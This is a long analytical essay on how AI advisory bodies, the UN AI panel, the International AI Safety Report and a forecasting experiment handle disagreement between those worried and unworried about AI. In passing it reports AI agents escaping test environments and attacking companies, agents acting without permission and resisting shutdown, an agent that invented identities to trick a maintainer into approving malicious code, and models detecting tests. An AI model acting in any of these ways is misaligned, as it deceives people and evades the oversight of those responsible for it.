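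The members disagree about oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes one camp, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, that has quietly encouraged some oversight. Sacks and the defence under secretary, Emil Michael, are wary of anything that might slow development. But they all want to win the AI race and disagree only about how. Scott Kupor, the personnel director, told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win. A critic in the sense used for a mixed body would question that aim, or ask whether winning is as valuable as the competitors believe.

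The White House said that the task force would consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates as well as AI companies, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Trump's announcement also mentioned religious organisations. Critics in such groups can expect to state their concerns, but the groups will not see drafts or vote on what goes to the president.

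The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, which ends in mid-February 2027 unless the government extends it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the members agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability".

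The council is an odd choice to write a report on risk. FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* lists its first 13 appointees, including Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Sacks co-chairs the council, so he takes part in the group that ordered the report and helps lead the group that will write it. R&D World's *A science council without scientists* counts one academic among the 13, the physicist John Martinis. On Biden's council, 20 of the 30 members belonged to the national academies of science, engineering or medicine.

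The science council is subject to the balance requirement. The 1983 case suggests that a president may fill a committee with executives if he wants business experience, and these executives understand AI. That defence is weaker when they are asked whether their own companies' models can escape control. They may still write a candid report, since they know about problems that outsiders have to guess at. But if they conclude that the risks are manageable, people who already distrust the companies will have no reason to believe them.

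The task force does have two large advantages over an advisory committee, speed and power. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that by 12 November Michael could describe progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The National AI Advisory Committee had recommended a system for reporting harmful AI events three years earlier, in November 2023, but officials took up the idea in earnest only after AI agents had broken out of their testing environments and attacked real companies.

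In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects AI companies to form an organisation to regulate themselves. He would include public-interest groups in it as advisers on safety standards. If the companies rejected their advice, the groups could say so publicly or take the matter to an official the task force had named. This would give critics a recognised way to complain, although it would help more if the official had to respond.

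### Canada's separate councils

Canada gives outside advisers a larger formal role but divides them by subject. By October 2026 it had separate councils for general AI strategy, technical advice, labour and culture. One advantage is that software companies cannot outvote trade unionists on a labour council. Cultural advisers also do not have to attend discussions of data centres, and members with a common background can probably agree on a report faster.

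The drawback appears when a decision affects several groups. Suppose the government has to decide whether companies may train AI on books and songs without paying for them. Advisers on culture would probably want compulsory payment. Advisers on strategy might warn that this would drive companies abroad, and technical advisers might say that nobody can reliably trace a model's output to a particular song. Each set of advisers could write a sensible, unanimous report and ignore the other two.

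On a single committee, the novelist could ask the software executive how much the company could afford, and the executive could ask what kind of payment would satisfy authors. They might still not agree, but they would learn whether the dispute was about the principle or the price. With separate councils, civil servants have to guess at the compromise, usually in private, and the minister can quote whichever council is most convenient and truthfully claim to have followed expert advice.

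Separation also changes which criticisms people can make. Someone who thinks the country should not build frontier AI at all has an opinion about strategy, but on a labour or culture council that person would mostly discuss how to soften the effects of a decision others have made. Critics could hold half of all the seats and still have nobody to argue with about whether the country should build frontier AI.

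A government can divide work among specialists and still have proponents and critics debate each other. The US committee split its early work among five groups, on subjects such as the workforce and competitiveness, but published one report in the name of all its members. A smaller change would be to let each Canadian council comment on the others' drafts and to publish the comments.

### State committees and new laws

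American states have created far more AI committees than the federal government has. *Regulating AI* counts 31 states with at least one committee and 18 that had published a report. Some committees are new, and others are existing legislative committees with an extra task. Their reports run from five to 100 pages.

The researchers scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, from health to transport. The reports gave more attention to benefits. In government services, for example, they earned 83 percent of the possible points for benefits and 58 percent for risks. They mentioned no risks in agriculture. The reports covered discrimination and misinformation about as often as the research literature does, but none of them discussed AI that pursues goals of its own, although nearly half of the academic sources did.

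The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers took their academic sources from a collection of works about risk, while economic growth was one of the aims of 11 of the 18 committees. But a state legislator who relied on these reports would have been poorly prepared for the escapes of AI agents in 2026. A committee member who worried about loss of control could have raised the subject, even if the other members thought it far-fetched.

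*Regulating AI* cites work by Parinandi and colleagues, who found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. One would expect this pattern even if the committees had no influence, because legislators who are worried about AI have reason both to set up a committee and to pass laws. A state with a large professional legislature can also do either more easily. Sometimes the law comes first, as in Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024 and in the same session created a task force to suggest improvements.

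The timing also makes it hard to tell whether committees led to laws. States had enacted one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, and committees spread across the country during the same period, so the two would tend to appear together whether or not one caused the other. A law worded like a committee recommendation that nobody had proposed before would be more convincing evidence. Researchers could also compare states with and without committees that were considering the same bill.

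### Whose evidence and concerns reach officials

People without a seat on any committee can still write to the government. US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them, and they often ask for comments on broader questions too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the responses to 40 AI-related calls for comment. Earlier researchers had warned that companies could overwhelm officials with technical information, and compared the strategies of AI companies with those of the tobacco industry.

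Tran and colleagues found nearly the reverse in these comments. At equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which mostly cited websites. The trade associations that represent companies were more careful and cited laws and government documents, so companies may rely on their associations to find sources.

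This is encouraging for critics because it suggests they do not lack evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence persuades officials. Tran and colleagues counted citations, not their effects. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also point out that companies have other routes to influence, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. An executive on the president's science council has little need to be cited.

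These figures include very little from ordinary people. The original collection held 13,698 comments, and the researchers dropped 10,452 that were attachments or under two pages long. About four-fifths of those came from individuals. This was reasonable for a study of evidence, since short comments from the public rarely cite sources. But an official short of time might apply the same filter and miss most of what the public said.

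*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares public participation in a US consultation on AI models that anyone can download with participation in broader consultations in Australia and Colombia.

| Country | Comments received | Who sent them |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510 | Individuals 36%, companies 24%, of those published |
| United States | 326 | Individuals 74%, companies 9% |
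| Colombia | 73 | Academics 58%, individuals 1% |

None of the governments advertised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had used what they heard. They concluded that such consultations are unlikely to build trust. Australia made the most effort, with a virtual town hall for 345 people and round tables, but did not publish a list of attendees.

The lack of a reply to the comments matters more than their small number. A larger number would not necessarily have helped, since Britain's debate on genetically modified crops collected over 36,000 forms without becoming representative. Officials may well have learned something from the comments without saying so, but the people who wrote them cannot tell whether they were ignored.

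An advisory committee could read the comments and explain publicly which ones it accepted and why. The European Union's expert group did roughly this with the 500 responses to its draft guidelines. A committee that included critics would be less likely to overlook comments that its other members found irritating.

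## The United Nations scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

Most of the AI committees described so far were meant to tell governments what to do. Two international projects, a scientific panel at the United Nations and the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the evidence and are not supposed to make recommendations. This makes it easier for people who disagree about AI to work on one text, but the text does not settle the decisions they disagree about.

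### Two designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. It argued that experts disagreed so widely about advanced AI that governments had no shared account to act on, and that some dangers might require action before they appeared. Its 11 authors included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel.

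Ho and colleagues wanted the commission's governing bodies to represent many regions, which would make its findings more legitimate, and its working groups to consist mostly of scientists. They did not ask for a balance of opinions about AI. They also had doubts about their plan, because research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, whereas the IPCC's latest assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. Without an established science, experts nominated by governments would find it harder to resist political pressure. They thought less official panels might keep up better with the technology.

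Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wrote from Oxford while governments were negotiating the UN panel. (Trager had also worked on the 2023 design.) They gave each interested group its own place:

- A council of 40 member states would approve the experts and the annual report.
- A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report. Nobody who currently worked for a government or a company, or took significant money from one, could join.
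- Four working groups would supply the material. Each could include up to three experts with ties to industry.
- One council for industry and another for civil society would comment on drafts.

The independent experts would make the report credible, and the states would give it political influence. Companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, and civil society groups notice harm to people the other members might overlook.

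The experts would have to include every credible position, and any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent. The industry and civil society councils could add one only if all their members agreed, so a divided council could add none. For example, the civil society council might never agree on a footnote if one member feared extinction and another thought such fears were marketing.

A bigger problem is that the states could rewrite the experts' text by a two-thirds vote, so 27 governments could change a scientific finding. Governments also review key IPCC documents line by line, but their changes must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. Morse and colleagues preferred a vote because a yearly report leaves little time for consensus, and they thought governments would pay more attention to a report they had approved.

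### How the UN appointed its panel

The UN chose a simpler structure for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to Spain's Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals and write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". No council of states can amend the report. Governments question the co-chairs up to twice a year and receive the report at an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

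The negotiators changed who would choose the panel's members. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a May 2025 version with a 20-person appointment committee, half of it nominated by states. In the final version, the secretary-general recommends a list of people and the General Assembly appoints them.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the secretary-general to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, a range of disciplines, a balance of regions and genders, and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest, though a conflict did not automatically disqualify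 them. As in the 2023 design, none of the criteria concerned a candidate's opinion of AI.

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel, and on 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 whom the secretary-general had chosen. The United States had insisted on a recorded vote, which was 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

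The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. AP (2026) reported further objections that the selection had not been transparent and that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies on AI. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one of its members, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said he had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

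The complaint about transparency has some merit. The criteria were public, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a country that objected to one person could only abstain or vote against all 40. But a more open procedure would hardly have satisfied the United States, which did not want the UN to govern AI.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that Britain voted in favour but asked the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The French council on biotechnologies had shown the problems that can arise when such rules are unclear.

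### Who has a seat

The members come from 37 countries. According to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, they include people from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations.

People from the AI industry are present. Joëlle Barral has led research at Google DeepMind, for example, and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce.

The panel also includes strong critics of the industry. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, is a co-chair. When the panel published its first report, she said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Another member is Mark Coeckelbergh, the philosopher who had asked whether the ethicists on the European Union's expert group were only a fig leaf.

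Nobody on the list is widely known for arguing that fears of advanced AI are exaggerated, though some members may privately think so. The list does not include well-known sceptics of AI risk such as Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna or Gary Marcus. The other co-chair, Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophe.

The panel cites research by Kapoor and Narayanan, but citing critics does not give them a chance to object to a draft. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because people have adopted it so quickly. Electricity took decades to reach most households, while ChatGPT had 100 million users in two months. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread about as slowly as electricity did, would probably have pointed out that trying a free chatbot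 is much easier than wiring a house. In its own chapter on productivity, the panel supports their view by noting that factories had to be redesigned around electric motors before electricity raised productivity, and that firms may have to reorganise in a similar way for AI.

### How the panel words a disagreement

The members first met in March 2026 and published the preliminary report on 1 July. They divided into seven working groups, each on a subject such as economics or human rights, and held more than 60 online meetings and a three-day meeting in Madrid. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

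At the start of the report, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous") and say that nobody has to endorse every point. The report contains no minority opinions. Britain had asked what a member could do after losing an argument. When Bengio described the panel's working methods to governments in June, he explained the groups, the weekly meetings and the editing, but did not address that question.

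Where studies conflict, the panel usually presents the findings side by side. For example, it reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by roughly 15 percent, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the difference as evidence that AI has different effects under different institutions. That is possible, but the American figure covers one age group in certain occupations, so the results may differ simply because the studies looked at different workers. The panel is more careful in its list of evidence gaps, where it says that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about the labour market.

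On elections, experts disagree about how to interpret events. The report describes fake audio of politicians and a presidential election that a court annulled over digital interference. It adds that some experts attribute such events to AI while others dispute this, and that one platform denies having favoured a candidate. The report identifies the country as Romania only in a footnote, and it doesn't identify which experts hold which opinion. The wording is fair to both sides but makes it hard to judge who has the better case.

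The economic forecasts show that this method can also give sceptics real space. The lowest estimate the panel cites is that AI will add less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. In the most extreme scenario, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel explains that the forecasts depend on assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and whether new kinds of work appear. It also cites a large survey in which most of the disagreement was among people considering the same scenario for AI progress, so even experts who assume equally rapid progress disagree about its economic effects. An account of this disagreement is more useful to a finance minister than an average of the forecasts would be.

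### The floor and the ceiling

Ressa told the General Assembly on 19 June that the 40 members had to "build toward the center" to reach agreement. She said governments should therefore read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The quotations come from an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

Her description is candid, and it fits what happened when the EU's expert group softened its red lines. But she assumes that everything the members left out would have made the report more alarming. A member who found the draft too alarming would also have had to compromise, and the report wouldn't show that member's opinion either. What Ressa considers the minimum may be close to the most that another member would accept.

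The launch statement from the United Nations (2026) also quoted the co-chairs but none of the other 38 members. In it, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, and Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were too high. The report warns of possible catastrophe in more measured terms, but journalists were likely to quote the co-chairs. Allowing any member to add a short signed statement would have corrected this imbalance without reopening the agreed text.

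### How governments responded

Governments have argued more about the UN's role than about the panel's findings. At the June briefing, Uruguay warmly thanked the co-chairs on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The panel presented its report to governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

The consensus of 2025 had broken down by November. A committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft also covered support for the panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom objected, and Japan, Switzerland and Norway were among those that voted against it. The Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

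Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN review before the substantive talks had begun, and Canada called its own objections mainly procedural, so this was not a vote against the panel. The sponsors may also have put some countries off, since CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) lists Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua among Russia's co-sponsors. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had given the panel and the Dialogue.

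The vote does show that a shared description of the evidence can do little by itself. Ressa had told governments that if scientists from so many countries could find common ground, governments could too. But the scientists did not have to decide who should control AI, a question governments had avoided even while setting up the panel. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that one draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on governing AI, and the next for only a declaration. The final text mentions "common understandings".

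### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* resembles the less official kind of panel that Ho and colleagues thought might work better. It grew out of the summit Britain hosted in 2023, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report's senior advisers hold a wider range of views than the UN panel's members. In 2025 they included Geoffrey Hinton, who is worried about AI; Narayanan, who is sceptical; and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to bring only modest economic gains. Hinton and Narayanan stayed on for the 2026 edition. The advisers comment on the text but do not vote on it. The panel of government nominees can also suggest changes, but the writers, led by Bengio, have the final say.

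| | Who writes the text | What governments can do | How dissent appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford proposal | 15 to 20 independent experts | Change it by a two-thirds vote | Footnotes by states, or by a unanimous industry or civil society council |
| UN panel | The 40 members | Comment at briefings | None printed in the first report |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Experts led by Bengio | Comment through their nominees | One printed in the 2024 edition |

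The 2024 dissent came from a member of the international advisory panel who broadly supported the report. He or she objected that its language made humanity's prospects look bleak whatever anyone did, which might lead policymakers to take less notice. The report included the objection in a few lines, with no apparent harm to the report itself. Ressa's image of a floor leaves out this kind of complaint.

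On disputed points, the International AI Safety Report groups expert opinions. In 2025 it said that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Hinton and Narayanan can both accept that sentence because it includes both their views. But it does not give the number of experts in each group or show which group has the better evidence. The word "some" could make a view held by only a handful of experts seem as common as the others, or hide the fact that a large majority held it.

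The 2026 edition found that current systems still lacked the abilities that a loss of human control would require, but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. It also found that models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested. The escapes of AI agents later that year show how quickly an annual report on AI can go out of date, although they were not the lasting loss of control the report discussed. Two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 were an earlier attempt to address this problem.

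The latest edition also has a narrower scope, concentrating on risks from the most capable systems. It leaves more of the everyday harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, to bodies like the UN panel. This division of labour saves effort, but it could weaken the project's claim to unite different kinds of critics, because someone who cares mostly about biased software in job centres has less reason to help write a report that barely covers it.

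Bengio leads both projects, and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for several important points, so policymakers should not treat the two as independent confirmation of each other. One of those points is that the public depends largely on companies' goodwill for assurance that their models are safe. Another is the "evidence dilemma", the idea that governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late.

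### Describing evidence and recommending nothing

Like the planned science court, both projects try to separate facts from values. For example, the UN panel describes both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Such models let a country keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot cut off access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer has almost no ability to prevent misuse. Someone who wants every model released could accept this account, and so could someone who wants the most powerful ones kept secret.

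Proponents and critics could not both sign a report that said whether a government should allow the release of a model that could help terrorists, whether companies should need a licence to train one, or whether they should stop altogether. These are the questions on which the two sides differ most, and a minister who has read both reports still has to answer them without knowing how the experts would argue when faced with an actual choice. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI, another disputed subject, so its report does not assess autonomous weapons.

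A rule against recommendations is also hard to keep. The UN panel's report says that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that a complete ban on generative AI for minors would conflict with its benefits in education and healthcare, and that the UN is a promising place for governments and developers to talk. These suggestions are mild and many readers will agree with them, but they are still policy advice. Because the panel is not supposed to give advice, it neither defends these suggestions against alternatives, as an openly advisory body would have to, nor records whether any members disagreed.

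The rule can still leave room for policy analysis. An AI panel could set out what licensing, a pause and voluntary standards would each cost, what each might prevent and what would have to be true for each to work, as Germany's commission on nuclear power did for its four energy paths. Ho and colleagues wanted their commission to do similar work by studying how regulation affects innovation and how to manage dangerous capabilities.

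The main obstacle is a lack of evidence. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of measures for governing AI, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, and found that their real-world effects are rarely measured. It plans a separate brief on how well such measures work, and its first full report is due in 2027. In a review at the session that begins that September, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel should continue.

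## An experiment with people worried and unworried about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, paid 22 people to work out why they disagreed about AI. Half thought AI might well destroy humanity by 2100, and half thought this extremely unlikely. After eight weeks they could state each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their minds. The group had no decision to advise on, but the institute recorded everyone's opinion before and after, which nobody did for the members of Germany's commission on nuclear power.

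### The tournament of 2022

The institute had already run a similar project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people made forecasts about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier competitions. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Participants had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

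Some readers blamed the format because they thought the participants had discussed AI too little and few of the experts could make the case for worrying about it. The 2023 experiment addressed both complaints by having fewer participants and giving them much more time to discuss AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they chose the two groups. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the study. A version of the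 report later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

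The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. At the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2 percent) was still below the lowest in the worried group (2.4 percent).

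Little of even this small movement came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how politicians and the public responded to AI that spring, just after GPT-4 came out. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written themselves. One exception, which a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, was that the sceptics left out the worried group's leading argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. They omitted it even though it mirrors their own argument that humanity will die out only if many things go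 wrong.

Both arguments multiply the probabilities of a long series of events and arrive at a small number. The result depends on which outcome someone treats as the default, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which default is right. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived.

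Another reader thought the argument for AI risk was probably weak if it didn't persuade the superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy. The reader believed they had little to lose by deciding that the risk was 2 or 3 percent, whereas people who work on AI safety have a strong stake in being right. This is reasonable, but it depends on how well superforecasters predict AI in particular.

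### How much one answer could help

In this experiment, a "crux" is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was. The organisers calculated what a no would imply.

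The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI models. The organisers calculated the crux's effect on all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, and ranked the pairs by that effect. The forecasts below are from the middle pair, identified by their pseudonyms.

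| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance of a yes at 15 percent, and Yael put it at 31.5 percent. Averaging their odds gives 22.2 percent. They should therefore expect a gap of about 21.7 points after learning the answer (0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2), one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities, and get 21.5 points. By their measure, learning the answer to the best question closes about 5 percent of the gap.

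A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. All the expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly to a yes than Blake, going from 0.1 to 1 percent, but thought a yes very unlikely.

Other questions hindered agreement. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the worried group said it would learn most from whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. A mixed advisory body that cites one side's favourite experts can therefore expect to convince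 mainly that side. It might do better to agree early on who should run tests and what would count as a bad result.

Agreeing on the facts would not always help either. Ten participants said that world economic growth of more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four saw no effect. Such growth might mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control powerful AI. The planned American science court could have established the growth rate without resolving the disagreement about what it meant for the risk of catastrophe.

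### The next thousand years

The groups' answers were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Worried median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
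| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected robots, widespread adoption and the last few difficult tasks to take much longer than the worried group did.

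80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasises that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. They do, but nobody has shown that people can forecast AI a century ahead, let alone a thousand years. The figures are better evidence of the sceptics' attitudes, and show that most of them did not regard AI as harmless.

Members of an advisory body can support the same policy for different reasons. One sceptic in the experiment wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy as a 25 percent chance, since both were "too damn high". The members of Germany's commission on nuclear power agreed on scenarios but not on what to choose. Some participants in this experiment might have done the opposite and agreed on a safety rule while their forecasts stayed far apart, but this is a guess because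 the organisers never asked them to recommend anything.

### What the experiment leaves out

The organisers deliberately recruited people with extreme views and left out those in between, who might have been easier to persuade or helped the others compromise. Twenty-two people is a small sample, and recruiting through the funder's network probably made the worried group more alike than worried experts in general.

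The organisers sorted people by how likely they thought catastrophe was, so the two groups did not correspond to proponents and critics. A sceptic might still have wanted strict regulation. Critics who think AI is oversold were largely missing, since the median sceptic put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90 percent.

The answers about cruxes were also unstable. In one case, participants forecast the chance of catastrophe if AI killed people in two increasingly deadly incidents by 2030. The worried group's median was 37 percent when participants spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent about an hour on a more detailed version.

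The participants had no decision to make, and this could have affected the result in either direction. Members of a real committee have to produce a report, which gives them a reason to compromise, but they may also have an employer or a party to answer to. The experiment removed both pressures, so it is better evidence about whether argument changes beliefs than about whether opponents can agree on a report.

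### The cruxes by late 2026

In 2023 the worried group gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20 percent. AI has since solved longstanding mathematical problems. Another question was about AI coding tools, which are now widely used. But neither development would have moved the median sceptic's forecast by more than 0.02 percentage points.

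Whether AI would match skilled forecasters is harder to settle. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) disputes the institute's July 2026 report that AI had drawn level with superforecasters. Professional forecasters still beat the AI systems in a tournament early that year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

The best crux remains unresolved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes METR's view that the agents could not have withstood a determined effort by the company to shut them down. METR expected this to change quickly and planned another assessment for late 2026.

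The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and several have since taken place. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. This comes close to another of the cruxes, whether a leading model would show that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period. The median sceptic had given that a 5 percent chance of happening by 2030.

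The sceptics' 2023 answers suggest that a yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast only to 0.22 percent. But people are poor judges of how they will react. The worried participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several later lowered them because politicians had started paying attention. Researchers would have to ask the sceptics again to find out whether the incidents of 2026 have changed their forecasts more than they predicted.

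The 2022 tournament provides a partial check on whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual results, while experts had assigned 24.6 percent. This weakens the argument that superforecasters' doubts count heavily against the case for AI risk, since those doubts rested partly on an expectation of slow progress. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and people with better short-term records did not tend toward any particular view of the long-term risks.

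### Studies that found more movement

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 changed more minds in about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a short talk and answer Kestin's questions and counterarguments. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. The median answer rose from the range around 50 percent to the range around 70 percent, but the average rose by only six points.

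People new to the subject changed their views most. Among those who had heard only a little about it, 60 percent became more worried and nobody became less worried. Two of the ten self-described experts became less worried, and none became more worried. The size of the effect is uncertain because the audience had chosen to attend, nobody surveyed a comparison group, and one of the study's two authors was the speaker. The pattern is plausible, however, and is a problem for mixed advisory bodies, because their members have usually heard the other side's arguments before. A good debate between them may have more effect on a legislator who is new to the subject.

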